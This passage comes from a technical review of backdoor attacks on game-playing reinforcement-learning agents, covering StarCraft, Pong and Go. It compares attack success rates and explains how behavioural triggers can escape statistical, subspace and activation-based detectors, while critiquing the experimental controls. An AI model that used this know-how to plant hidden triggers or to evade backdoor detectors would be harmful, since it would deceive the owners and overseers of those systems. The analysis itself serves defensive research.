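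Li and colleagues also tested their attack on ten small physical robots that had learned to gather in one place. The hostile robot drew another away from the group, which none of the competing attacks achieved. This makes it more plausible that one member can mislead others outside a simulator. But the attacker controlled the hostile robot from the start, so the test is not evidence that a hidden backdoor would still work on physical robots.

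### How often the backdoored team wins

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST on three StarCraft maps with teams trained with VDN, QMIX and MAPPO. The team has eight marines on 8m, three on 3m, and five units of two kinds on 2s3z. The game's built-in script controls the enemies.

| Map | Algorithm | Clean team wins | Backdoored team wins, no trigger | Backdoored team wins, trigger | Published "attack success rate" |
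|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 100.0% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 100.0% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% |

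The last column is a relative drop in wins. For VDN on 8m, the calculation is

$$\frac{95.6 - 3.1}{95.6} \approx 0.968$$

which Fang and colleagues give as 96.7%. This is different from a trigger success rate, because it depends on who wins the match. A team that normally wins 10% of its matches and never wins after the trigger would also score 100%, although the attack would change the result of only one match in ten. The clean StarCraft teams win nearly every match, so here the relative drop is close to the drop in percentage points.

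Measuring relative change also makes the harm to ordinary play look small. With MAPPO on 2s3z, the backdoored team's untriggered winning rate is 7.3% lower in relative terms, but the share of matches it fails to win more than quadruples, from 2.1% to 9.2%. An owner with a clean team for comparison could detect that difference by running a couple of hundred matches with each team. The VDN teams would be harder to catch, since their winning rates fall by less than two percentage points on every map.

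BLAST does less damage to MAPPO teams, which still win 13% to 18% of their matches after the trigger. Fang and colleagues conclude that MAPPO is somewhat more robust but don't explain why. The difference may come from random variation in the number of changed actions. It may also arise because the attack trains on stored matches, which suits VDN and QMIX better. MAPPO is designed to learn from matches played by its current policy or a very recent version.

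The size of the team matters too. On 3m the backdoored marine is a third of the team, so even if it simply left, two marines would face three enemies. The VDN team's average return fell from 19.64 to 2.73, which means the team hardly hurt the enemy. On 8m the return fell from 19.55 to 10.05, so the larger team did considerable damage before it lost. The results on 8m and 2s3z are therefore better evidence that one agent can make a team lose even when it is only a small part of that team.

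One badly behaved member can ruin a StarCraft team without being trained to mislead the others. Lin and colleagues report 3.4%, apparently the win rate, for a team with one member that acts at random. Fang and colleagues include no comparison with an agent that acts at random or stops fighting, so their win rates don't show how much of the damage comes from misleading teammates.

### What happens after the trigger

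Individual matches give more direct evidence. On 8m, Yu and colleagues followed a QMIX team that had spread out to attack the enemy. After the trigger, the backdoored marine left the main battle but stayed within its teammates' sight. Marines 3 and 7 moved to poor positions or switched from shooting to moving. The others faced the enemy with less support and died, and the backdoored marine died last. Fang and colleagues show the same pattern for VDN teams on 8m and 2s3z.

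The clean teammates also stopped concentrating their fire. In StarCraft, a badly wounded unit shoots as well as a healthy one, so a team benefits from killing enemies one at a time. Suppose four marines face four enemies and each enemy dies after four hits. If all the marines shoot at the same enemy, they kill one per round, and the enemies fire $4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10$ shots. If each marine picks a different enemy, all four enemies survive until the fourth round and fire 16 shots, 60% more, although the marines shoot just as often.

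The clean teammates acted as they did in the clean match until the trigger, after which their actions became more scattered, with fewer attacks and more movement. Li and colleagues observed similar behavior in a larger StarCraft battle, where ten units faced eleven. Their hostile member split the team into groups that reached the enemy at different times, and the units that had arrived shot at different targets. So the weakness is in how clean teammates respond to a misbehaving member, and the backdoor hides that member until the attacker wants it to act.

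Fang and colleagues attribute the teammates' response to cooperative training, in which agents learn to take account of one another. An agent that has always had competent teammates may have learned to move when one of them retreats. The published matches are consistent with this explanation, but they are single examples and don't show how often teammates follow the backdoored agent or how many defeats result.

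### Delayed effects in Pursuit

In Pursuit, eight agents try to surround ten evaders. Each agent that helps to surround an evader earns 5 points, and every agent loses 0.01 points per step. Fang and colleagues attacked VDN and QMIX teams. They report that the average reward fell in matches with the trigger and returned to its original level in matches without it. They present these results as training curves and give no final scores.

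Fang and colleagues also compared individual agents' rewards in a clean match and a poisoned one that started from the same random seed. The clean agents earned the same rewards in both matches until the attack began. During the attack they earned less in the poisoned match, and most didn't recover quickly afterward. The researchers attribute the slow recovery to the agents' positions, because the backdoored agent had drawn some teammates to places from which they couldn't immediately surround the remaining evaders.

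The harm can therefore continue after the backdoored agent returns to normal play. But the damage may be modest, because a 40-step delay reduces each agent's reward by only 0.4 points, less than a tenth of what it earns from one capture. The total reward would fall substantially only if the team missed captures altogether.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Both attacks work best when the two parts of the reward have equal weight. The table gives the relative drop in wins on 8m for different values of $\lambda$, the weight on changing teammates' next actions.

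| $\lambda$ | 2024 attack, VDN | 2024 attack, QMIX | BLAST, VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 69.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.2 | 90.6% | 82.4% | – |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 90.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.8 | 68.6% | 70.0% | – |
| 1 | 13.2% | 11.2% | 16.4% |

Most of the damage comes from the part of the reward that favors bad outcomes. Without any reward for changing teammates' actions, BLAST still reduces the VDN team's wins by 84.4%, and adding that reward increases the reduction by another 12 points. When the agent is rewarded only for changing teammates' actions, the attack largely fails, cutting the team's winning rate by 16.4%, from 95.6% to about 80%. This is probably because the reward counts every change equally, so the backdoored agent earns as much when a teammate switches from one sensible target to another as when a teammate walks into enemy fire.

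The enemy unit also made the trigger moves in the matches at $\lambda = 1$, and the team usually won. The moves alone are therefore unlikely to explain most of the defeats, although showing them to a clean team would test this more directly.

BLAST's relative drop for VDN is about five points larger than the 2024 attack's at both $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so replacing the reversed team reward with the failure-state term seems to help. The published tables don't give the variation between training runs, so part of the gain could be chance. Both papers report the loss in ordinary play as a "clean performance variance rate", but Yu and colleagues calculate it from winning rates and Fang and colleagues from returns. Measured by winning rates in both cases, the loss fell from 3.7% to 2.0% for VDN and from 3.9% to 3.4% for QMIX.

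Fang and colleagues also tried poisoning rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Higher rates made the trigger more damaging but also hurt ordinary play, and they considered 5% the best compromise. Even their highest rate is half the 40% at which the BackdooRL ant lost most often. But the two attacks train their agents differently, and BLAST starts from a policy that already plays well.

The attack period is fixed within each map, at 20 steps on 8m and 3m and 40 on 2s3z and in Pursuit. The limited period is meant to keep the attack inconspicuous, but on 8m, 20 steps can be about two-thirds of a match. In the example from Yu and colleagues, the attack ran from step 11 to step 30, and the clean team had won its match by step 31. A test with periods of 5 or 10 steps would show whether a short disruption is enough to make a StarCraft team lose.

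## Does the trigger cause the failure, or would an unfamiliar opponent cause it anyway?

A policy trained with one set of opponents and teammates may play badly with or against others. So when a backdoored agent loses to an opponent that stands still or paces back and forth, the backdoor may be responsible, or the behavior may be strange enough to beat a clean agent too. Showing a clean agent the same trigger would help distinguish these explanations, but most of the main attack experiments don't include that test.

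### Clean policies can also collapse

BackdooRL trained its losing policy by adapting a 2020 method that Adam Gleave and colleagues developed to exploit clean policies. In the original method, an opponent trains against a frozen player and only has to find behavior that this player handles badly, even if it never becomes good at the game in general. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy.

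*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network, but could not read or change its parameters. It learned to steer games toward positions where KataGo's stones form a ring that KataGo then fails to defend. The attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version that used 4,096 search steps per move. One of the paper's authors learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

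Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that self-play caused this weakness, which nobody planted. A program that practices only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may never explore the positions it misjudges. They ruled out one other explanation, the type of neural network, because the ring attack also beat a Go program they trained with a different type.

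Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Later versions stopped losing to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker and it won again. Against KataGo's strongest network of May 2024, it won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps without using rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented KataGo from recapturing.

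Tseng and colleagues also put a program through nine rounds of attack and defense. By the end, it could beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program, won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps. As of mid-2024, the ring weakness was harder to exploit but still there.

The maker of a backdoor chooses the trigger in advance and can use it immediately, whereas someone who wants to exploit a natural weakness has to find one first. The newly trained Go attacker needed 500 days of GPU time to win 60% of games against a program using only 256 search steps. Once found, though, a natural weakness looks much like a backdoor to the program's owner, because in both cases a series of legal moves makes a strong player lose.

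Separately trained policies are also more likely to share a natural weakness than a backdoor. The ring attack works on several separately trained Go programs, while a planted response should occur only in the policy that someone trained to give it. Testing the trigger on a clean policy is therefore a good way to distinguish a backdoor from a natural weakness.

### The four-cell test

A complete test measures performance in four conditions:

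| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean policy | $C_0$ | $C_1$ |
| Backdoored policy | $B_0$ | $B_1$ |

The damage due to the backdoor is the backdoored policy's loss minus the clean policy's loss:

$$D = (B_0 - B_1) - (C_0 - C_1)$$

*TrojDRL* requires that the trigger leave a clean policy's score almost unchanged, so $C_0$ and $C_1$ should be about equal. With a behavioral trigger, $C_1$ could be lower than $C_0$ because the trigger disrupts the clean agent's play, or higher because the triggering agent wastes time performing it.

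BackdooRL reports every cell except $C_1$, the clean agent's winning rate when the trigger is present. In Run to Goal (Ants), the trigger lowered the backdoored ant's winning rate by 26.1 percentage points, and a clean ant won 51.0% of games without the trigger. If a clean ant won 60% of games against an opponent that pauses, the backdoor would account for a drop of 35.1 points. If it won only 41%, the backdoor would account for 16.1 points.

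The experiment with different poisoning rates helps narrow this range. Against a triggering opponent, the ant won 44.2% of games when 10% of its training data contained the trigger, and 26.0% when 40% did. The opponent performed the same trigger in both cases, so its standing still can't explain the difference. If light poisoning doesn't make an ant better at handling the trigger, a clean ant should also win at least 44.2%. The trigger alone would then lower its win rate by no more than about 7 points, and the backdoor would account for at least 19 of the 26. This assumes that the clean ant in the main experiment is a fair comparison and that heavier poisoning didn't also weaken the ants' ordinary play.

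For the humanoids, the best substitute evidence comes from the backdoor detector that Guo and colleagues built. The detector plays against a humanoid for ten steps, then stands still for 50 more and checks whether the humanoid falls. It found no way to make clean humanoids fall, even though it stood still for those 50 steps in every attempt. So a motionless opponent doesn't seem to be enough to make a clean humanoid fall, at least not one trained as theirs were.

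### Clean learners that face the trigger

Liu and colleagues report all four cells for three of their games. In each game, the trigger is standing still. The table shows how the learner's return changes when triggers rise from 0% to 30% of steps. The backdoored learners were trained at a 3% poisoning rate.

| Game | Who performs the trigger | Clean learner | Backdoored learner | Damage due to the backdoor |
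|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent | 18.9 → 19.4 | 15.3 → 9.4 | 6.4 |
| Simple Push | Opponent | −24.4 → −24.5 | −42.7 → −93.2 | 50.4 |
| Volleyball Pong | Teammate | 12.1 → 10.4 | 10.0 → 3.3 | 5.0 |

In Pong, the clean learner did slightly better when its opponent kept stopping, so the backdoored learner's drop of 5.9 points understates the harm from the backdoor. The clean learner could have gained at most 2.1 points, because a perfect score is 21. In Simple Push, the trigger made almost no difference to the clean learner. In the cooperative game, an idle teammate also hurt the clean learner, which accounts for 1.7 of the 6.7 points the backdoored learner lost.

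The Pong results also show why an experimenter needs $B_0$. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased the trigger success rate from 33.4% to 55.4%, yet the drop caused by the triggers shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The more heavily poisoned learner was a worse player even without triggers, scoring 12.2. An experimenter who compared its triggered score of 10.5 with the clean learner's ordinary score of 18.9 would attribute an 8.4-point drop to the triggers, but 6.7 of those points were lost without them.

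Liu and colleagues give no such comparison for Boxing, where their attack was most successful. For Surround, they tested the triggering agent against a clean opponent. They write that performing the trigger reduces this agent's return, but the published figures rise slightly, from 9.63 without triggers to 9.72 with triggers in 30% of steps. The figures may be the clean opponent's returns, which would fit the pattern in Pong. Either way, the change is much smaller than the backdoored LSTM learner's fall from 9.0 to 0.7.

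The trigger success rate needs a baseline as well, because a player may make the attacker's chosen moves by chance after a trigger. Chance explains little of the result in Surround, where the backdoored learner gave the four-step response 0.7% of the time against an ordinary opponent and 83.2% after the trigger. Liu and colleagues give no comparable figure for Pong, which has only three useful actions, so some of the 34.4% success rate there may be chance.

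Fang and colleagues don't report how a clean team performs when an enemy unit makes BLAST's trigger moves. Their relative drop in wins uses only two of the four cells, $B_1$ and $C_0$. But retraining starts from a copy of the clean policy, so the first point on each training curve for triggered matches should show how an almost clean team copes with the trigger. Fang and colleagues say that these curves fall as training continues, so the trigger moves did less harm at the start than at the end. This fits another of their results, that the team usually won despite the trigger when BLAST was trained only to change its teammates' actions.

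### What if one member simply stops helping?

Even if a clean team copes well with the trigger, a backdoored team might lose only because one of its members has stopped fighting. To measure how much of the harm comes from the backdoored member misleading its teammates, an experimenter would have to replace that member with an unhelpful clean one from the moment the trigger is complete until the attack period ends.

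The comparison depends on how the replacement behaves. An idle marine still draws enemy fire away from its teammates, unlike one removed from the game. A marine that acts at random might wander into the enemy or get in the way. The BLAST marine on the 8m map left the battle and died last, so the closest comparison would be a marine scripted to leave the fight.

Fang and colleagues didn't run this test, but the effect of unfamiliar behavior alone could be large. Lin and colleagues' StarCraft team apparently lost nearly every match when one member acted randomly. In Volleyball Pong, a clean learner's return fell by 14% when its teammate was idle for 30% of the steps.

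Chen, Qiu and Zhang's mixed teams also played on 8m with QMIX, and one member trained on reversed team rewards cut the return by 52%. BLAST, which specifically rewards the backdoored agent for misleading its teammates, cut the QMIX team's return by 51%, from 19.73 to 9.67. A special reward for misleading teammates therefore doesn't seem necessary to do this much damage. The comparison is rough, because Chen and colleagues' agent can misbehave for the rest of the match, whereas BLAST's attack period is 20 steps, and an agent trained on reversed rewards may also learn to mislead its teammates.

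A missing member matters most in a small team. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, takes a force's strength to be the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. For $n - 1$ units to match $n$ enemies, each must be more effective than an enemy unit by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2$$

This is about 1.31 for seven marines facing eight on 8m, but 2.25 for two facing three on 3m. Trained teams fight better than the scripted enemy, since they win nearly all their matches with equal numbers. A 31% advantage per marine is plausible, but a 125% advantage is much less plausible.

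Two marines would therefore probably lose to three enemy marines whatever their teammate did, unless that teammate had done a lot of damage before the trigger. Removing one marine would be a more informative test on 8m, where the remaining seven might still win.

### Did the detector find planted triggers or natural weaknesses?

The same doubt applies to defenders. Guo and colleagues' detector searches for pseudo-triggers, which are action sequences that set off a backdoor without necessarily matching the attacker's original trigger. It may also find sequences that exploit a policy's natural weaknesses rather than a backdoor.

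Guo and colleagues give two reasons to think that the trigger causes the failure, and that an unfamiliar opponent wouldn't cause it anyway. The detector found nothing when they ran it on clean agents, and most of the pseudo-triggers resembled the planted triggers more than they resembled ordinary play.

The result with clean agents is the stronger argument, but it applies only to weaknesses that the detector could have found. The detector could act for 10 steps against humanoids and 40 against ants before it had to stand still, while an adversarial policy like those Gleave and colleagues trained can act throughout the match. Clean humanoids may well have natural weaknesses that take more than 10 steps to expose.

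The clean and backdoored agents also differed in architecture and training. Outside Sumo, the clean agents had networks without memory and learned by playing, using PPO, while the backdoored agents had LSTMs and learned by imitating recorded games. In Sumo the clean agents did have LSTMs, and the detector still found nothing, so memory alone doesn't explain the difference. But those agents had also learned through PPO, so the training method could still matter. A humanoid that has only copied recorded movements may be unable to recover from a posture that the recordings don't include, which could make it easier to knock over even if its training data contained no triggers. A fairer control would be an LSTM trained in the same way on recordings of ordinary games.

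The resemblance between pseudo-triggers and planted triggers is less persuasive. Guo and colleagues judged it partly from t-SNE plots, which show complicated data in two dimensions. These plots tend to keep close neighbors together, but the distances between separate groups can be misleading. The resemblance was weakest in the ant game, where the planted trigger lay between the pseudo-triggers and ordinary actions. The difference between pseudo-triggers and ordinary play proves little, because actions that exploit a natural weakness would probably look unusual too.

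Even the four-cell test would miss a problem in Humanoid Sumo. Guo and colleagues' backdoored wrestlers often fell when their opponent merely looked unfamiliar, while clean wrestlers did not fall during the detector's search. The test would therefore attribute the falls to the backdoor. In a sense this would be right, because the weakness probably came from the attacker's training. But these wrestlers have not learned to respond to one chosen signal, so finding a pseudo-trigger for them is little help in understanding the original trigger.

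To check whether the trigger itself causes the failure, an experimenter could add a third condition to the test, with an unusual behavior that lasts as long as the trigger but that the attacker didn't choose. If the backdoor is specific to the trigger, the backdoored agent should play about as well against this behavior as against an ordinary opponent. Wang and colleagues had three different triggers and could have run such a test by showing an agent a trigger meant for another, but they don't report doing so. The closest available evidence comes from Chen, Chin and colleagues, who tested random movements in Run to Goal. These movements seldom set off the humanoid's backdoor but often set off the ant's.

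## Why is a behavioral trigger hard to see in observation statistics?

A behavioral trigger is hard to see in observation statistics because each of its steps is a legal move that players also make in clean games, and only the order of the steps is unusual. A pixel patch stamped on the screen, by contrast, changes pixels that never change in ordinary play. The backdoored agent can also respond after the trigger has disappeared from view, in which case no single observation contains both the trigger and the response. And a defender who has recorded only clean games may have no example of the trigger to study. A defender may face some of these obstacles without the others.

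### Counting moves and counting sequences

Suppose an opponent chooses among five moves (north, south, east, west and stay) with equal probability, and each game lasts 60 steps. In 5% of the games, an attacker replaces four of the random moves with west, east, west, east. The trigger then takes up

$$0.05 \times \frac{4}{60} \approx 0.33\%$$

of all steps. Half of these are moves west, so the overall share of moves west rises from 20.0% to 20.1%. To tell that difference from chance, even at two standard errors, a defender would need about 640,000 steps, or more than 10,000 games.

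Counting four-step sequences works much better. There are $5^4 = 625$ possible sequences, and a 60-step game has 57 places where one can start, so a particular sequence should appear about nine times in 100 random games. The attacker's triggers add another five. A defender who checks all 625 sequences has to allow for some appearing unusually often by chance, but would still need only about 600 games to notice the excess.

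Longer triggers stand out even more. There are $5^8 = 390{,}625$ possible eight-step sequences, and any particular one should appear by chance only once in about 7,400 games. A defender who found the same eight moves five times in 100 games would have good reason to be suspicious. The number of possible sequences therefore makes a trigger hard to find by testing sequences on the policy one by one, but easier to spot in recordings that already contain it.

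Real players don't move at random, which makes the counting harder. A unit that has just moved west is likely to keep going west, so some sequences are far more common than others. The defender needs to know how often each sequence occurs in honest play, and also has to guess the trigger's length.

### The attacker's problem with accidents

A short trigger made of common moves will also occur when nobody intends it. In the random game, the chance that a particular four-step sequence appears at least once is about

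$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{625}\right)^{57} \approx 0.09$$

So about 9% of clean games contain the trigger by accident, while the attacker shows it in only 5%.

A trigger sequence that occurred by accident in about 9% of ordinary games would interfere with training. In BLAST, for example, the attacker changes the reward only in poisoned matches, so an accidental trigger in any other match earns the ordinary team reward. At these rates, only about 38% of the games that contain the sequence would reward the bad response, and the rest would teach the agent to ignore the sequence. If the agent learned the response anyway, it would misbehave in about 9% of its ordinary games. The clean VDN team on the StarCraft map 8m loses only 4.4% of its matches, so its owner would probably notice the misbehavior.

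Adding a condition on position, as BLAST does, makes accidental triggers much rarer. If the opponent is in the right starting place in 1% of steps, the trigger appears by accident in about one game in 1,100. Extending the trigger to eight steps reduces this to one game in 7,400, but the triggering agent then spends twice as long performing it.

A rare trigger also leaves the defender with few examples. If it occurs by accident in one game in 1,100, a defender who records 1,000 clean games has about a 60% chance of recording at least one occurrence. But that would probably be a single bad game among the 44 or so that a clean VDN team would lose anyway, and its result would not distinguish it from the others.

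### How often a pause occurs in real play

Liu and colleagues found that, without a trigger, the backdoored learner in Surround gave the attacker's four-step response of doing nothing 0.7% of the time, and an eight-step version 0.09% of the time. Against a normal opponent, the learner chose each action about as often as a normal player did.

Both rates are higher than expected from the random game. With five equally likely actions, a particular four-step sequence would start at 0.16% of steps. If consecutive four-step pauses were independent, the eight-step rate would be 0.7% of 0.7%, or about 0.005%, but the measured rate is 18 times that. Players who stop giving commands in Surround tend to keep pausing. This helps disguise a pause used as a trigger, but it also means that innocent opponents will sometimes perform the trigger.

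Liu and colleagues conclude that a user would struggle to find the backdoor by analyzing abnormal actions. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, because they come from games without triggers and mostly count individual actions. After a trigger, the four-step response becomes more than a hundred times as common, so anyone who knew which moment to look at would see the difference immediately.

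The owner of a SCAB learner is also better placed than most defenders, because the owner runs the training and the triggers occur in the owner's own games. If the malicious partner has a 3% chance of starting a trigger at each ordinary step, it performs roughly 25,000 triggers in a million steps. An ordinary player, at the spontaneous rate of 0.7%, would produce about 7,000 such pauses. The owner could also count every combination of four moves by the partner and four by the learner. With five actions there are $625 \times 625 = 390{,}625$ combinations, which a computer can easily tally.

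Liu and colleagues report no such count, but they compared averages over whole training runs at a poisoning rate of 1%. In Pong, the average match lasted 5,177 steps without the attack and 5,241 with it, a difference well within the uncertainty. In Surround, the attack lengthened matches and roughly halved the size of the policy loss, the quantity PPO minimizes to update the policy. They nevertheless describe the training statistics as consistent with clean training. Such averages can miss a backdoor because they mix a few unusual steps with thousands of ordinary ones.

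An attacker could try to hide the signal entirely in the order of the moves, but this also makes the signal harder to learn. Liu and colleagues tested three-step triggers in Pong with an LSTM learner taught to respond by moving down three times. It responded to 65.1% of triggers when the trigger was up-up-up, but to 14.5% when it was down-pause-up or up-up-down. Mixed responses were also harder to teach. With a three-step pause as the trigger, the success rate was 62% to 67% for responses of three identical moves and 22% to 24% for the two mixed responses reported.

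Liu and colleagues attribute this to repeated moves having a more visible effect. A paddle that moves down, pauses and moves up ends roughly where it began, while one that moves up three times has clearly changed position. BLAST's trigger does alternate between west and east, but its attacker retrains the backdoored agent directly, so the attacker can reward the response without having to play well or badly against the agent.

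### Removing what clean play doesn't contain

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a defense that needs no examples of the trigger. From recordings of clean play, the defender estimates the safe subspace $E$ that Gao and colleagues later borrowed, with its directions of greatest variation $u_1, \dots, u_d$. Before the policy sees a state $s$, the defender replaces it with its projection onto $E$:

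$$P_E\, s = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (u_j^\top s)\, u_j$$

The policy itself stays as it is. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger $f$ to the state. Projection is linear, so the policy receives

$$P_E(s + f) = P_E\, s + P_E f$$

Projecting $f$ onto the safe subspace removes the trigger if $f$ lies entirely outside that subspace ($P_E f = 0$), but passes the trigger to the policy unchanged if $f$ lies inside it ($P_E f = f$).

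A state with two numbers shows the difference between a pixel trigger and a behavioral one. In clean play, the first number, the distance to an enemy, varies between 0 and 10, and the second, the brightness of a corner pixel, is always 0. The safe subspace therefore contains only the distance. A trigger that sets the pixel to 1 turns (5, 0) into (5, 1), and projecting onto the safe subspace restores (5, 0). A behavioral trigger in which the enemy alternates between distances 9 and 6 produces (9, 0), (6, 0), (9, 0) and so on, and the projection changes none of these states.

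Bharti and colleagues prove that the protected policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, even with triggers present, if the number of clean interactions is of the order of

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions of the state. This holds only if the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. The bound is also very large in practice. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ alone is 100 million. With 28,000 dimensions, roughly the scale of their Atari tests, and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives 2.8 trillion interactions before any constant factor.

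The method needs far less data than this when its assumption holds. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies a subspace defense to xApps, programs that control parts of a mobile network. It uses 2,048 clean states by default and reports full recovery with as few as eight. The trigger may depend on the whole history of observations, so a trigger that unfolds over time is not in itself a problem. But the paper assumes that the trigger stays outside the clean subspace and changes only what the agent observes, not the network's true state. With a behavioral trigger, the opponent really moves and the backdoored agent observes the move correctly, so the observation contains nothing false for a filter to remove. A filter that deleted the opponent's movements would leave the agent unable to play.

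Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested the defense on a trigger inside the subspace. They call this an in-distribution trigger because it fits the data the environment produces. It almost never occurs naturally but can be caused on purpose. In the Atari game Breakout, where a ball knocks tiles out of a wall, their trigger was a missing tile. They trained the backdoor with *TrojDRL*'s targeted method and compared the missing tile with a white 3×3 patch in the corner.

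The projection removed the patch, and the agent then scored better than in the clean environment. It brought no improvement against the missing tile, however many clean samples Vyas and colleagues used. Changing the number of dimensions also made little difference, apart from a slight gain above 25,000. The procedure took several days, longer than training the agent.

Vyas and colleagues say that this particular gap looks plausible but is practically impossible under the game's mechanics. A state can therefore lie inside the safe subspace without ever occurring in clean play. The subspace contains every weighted sum of its directions, so if each tile is missing in some clean states, the projection also accepts combinations of missing tiles that no real game would produce. A detector that estimated the probability of each whole screen might still catch the missing tile. It would have more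 trouble with a behavioral trigger, because its separate steps occur in clean games.

It might help to project several observations together, as happens when a network's input is a stack of frames. An enemy's distances over five steps then form one list, such as (9, 6, 9, 6, 9). If units seldom zigzag in clean play, part of this list lies outside the clean subspace, and the projection would remove that part. It would also remove zigzags made by an enemy that was only dodging fire.

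### BLAST against three detectors

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST against activation clustering, spectral signatures and BIRD. The first two were developed for classifiers and look for unusual activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce for each input. BIRD is a 2023 method for reinforcement learning.

For the activation methods, they let the backdoored VDN agent play on 8m and collected 28,000 clean samples and 950 triggered ones. They sorted the samples by the agent's action into six groups, five for movement and one for attack. Activation clustering reduced the next-to-last layer's activations to three dimensions and used k-means to divide each group into two clusters. One cluster should have contained the triggered samples, but they were mixed with the clean ones and the predictions were wrong.

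Spectral signatures give each sample an outlier score. With $h_i$ for the activations of sample $i$, $\bar{h}$ for their average and $v$ for the direction in which they vary most, the score is

$$\left( (h_i - \bar{h})^\top v \right)^2$$

The triggered and clean samples had about the same distribution of scores. Fang and colleagues show both sets of results as plots and give no error rates. They tested these two methods only with VDN on 8m.

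These detectors had an advantage that many defenders lack, since the data included 950 triggered samples. But the methods need the triggered group to be large or far from the rest, and here it made up only 3.3% of the data. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the spread within the two clusters. If the clean activations are roughly bell-shaped, cutting them in half reduces the spread more than separating a group of 3.3%, unless that group is more than about 4.5 standard deviations away. Clean activations in a battle also vary a lot with a unit's health, position and surroundings. The triggered samples could therefore differ from the clean ones without forming their own cluster.

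Grouping samples by action probably made detection harder too. If a backdoored marine retreats west after the trigger, the detector compares that sample with clean ones in which the marine also moved west. These samples are likely to be similar in the next-to-last layer, because that layer feeds directly into the choice of action. The grouping makes sense for image classifiers, where an attacker usually gives all the poisoned images the same wrong label, but BLAST's agent misbehaves through many different actions.

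BIRD searches for a change to the agent's observations that acts like a trigger, then runs the policy with and without that change. Its detection threshold is the largest continuous drop in reward without the change, plus a standard deviation. Fang and colleagues tested BIRD on all nine combinations of map and algorithm.

| Map | VDN | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | Missed | Missed | Missed |
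| 3m | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| 2s3z | Missed | Missed | Detected |

BIRD's two detections don't track how much damage the trigger did. On 3m, the trigger lowered the QMIX team's return from 19.81 to 2.28, a larger drop than the VDN team's, but BIRD missed the QMIX backdoor. It detected the backdoor in the MAPPO team on 2s3z, although that team still won 16.7% of its matches after the trigger. Fang and colleagues give no results for clean teams, so the two detections could be false alarms.

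They attribute all three failures to BLAST misbehaving after the trigger instead of during it. BIRD looks for a drop in reward while its artificial trigger is present, when the agent is still playing normally. This is plausible, but BIRD may also have failed because no change to a single observation can imitate an enemy's moves over five steps. A test with a one-step trigger and a delayed response would help separate the two explanations. The delay explains less about why the activation methods failed, since the agent's memory has to carry some trace of the trigger for as long as it misbehaves.

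### Activations that do separate

Vyas and colleagues found that a trigger can be visible in a policy's activations even when it is hard to see in the observations. They used a version of MiniGrid, a simple grid world, in which the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The agent sees seven squares ahead and three to each side. Each episode contains a wall of lava with a gap, plus a row of three extra lava squares. The trigger is the cross that forms when the extra squares line up with the wall, and the backdoored agent then walks into the lava.

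Vyas and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored agent with PPO and a convolutional network, each for 60 million frames. Without the trigger, both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes. The researchers then recorded the activations of the 256 units in the network that chooses the actions, using 3,682 samples in which the goal was visible and 3,219 in which the cross was visible. Many units responded differently to the goal than to the cross.

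The detector learns only from clean episodes. For each of 64 units, it records the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of activation over 10,000 such episodes. It flags a new episode as triggered if too many activations fall outside these ranges. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and falsely flagged 3% of clean ones.

The alarms are less useful when triggers are rare. If 5% of episodes contain a trigger, about 62% of the alarms are real. If only one episode in 1,000 does, the share falls to 3%, which means more than 30 false alarms for every real one.

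The experiment also lacks a control. A goal square and a cross of lava look different, so even a clean network should respond differently to them. Vyas and colleagues had a clean agent but don't report how its activations changed when it saw the cross. If they changed as much as the backdoored agent's, the detector would be responding to an unusual arrangement of lava instead of a backdoor. That could still be a useful warning, but it would work less well for a trigger made of ordinary observations.

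Several differences could explain why this detector succeeded where activation clustering failed on BLAST. In MiniGrid, the cross is visible when the agent decides to walk into the lava, whereas BLAST's agent keeps misbehaving for at least 20 steps after the enemy's last trigger move. Vyas and colleagues compared each neuron's activation with its range in clean play, which doesn't require the triggered samples to form a cluster, and they didn't sort the samples by action. A grid world with a few kinds of square may also produce less varied activations than a battle between 16 marines.

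The two results are therefore compatible. If BLAST's agent relies on its memory of the trigger, its recurrent network stores that information, even though activation clustering didn't find it. Running Vyas and colleagues' detector on the agent's memory units would test this directly. Fang and colleagues describe the detector in their review of defenses but didn't include it in their experiments.

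### Looking at the response instead of the trigger

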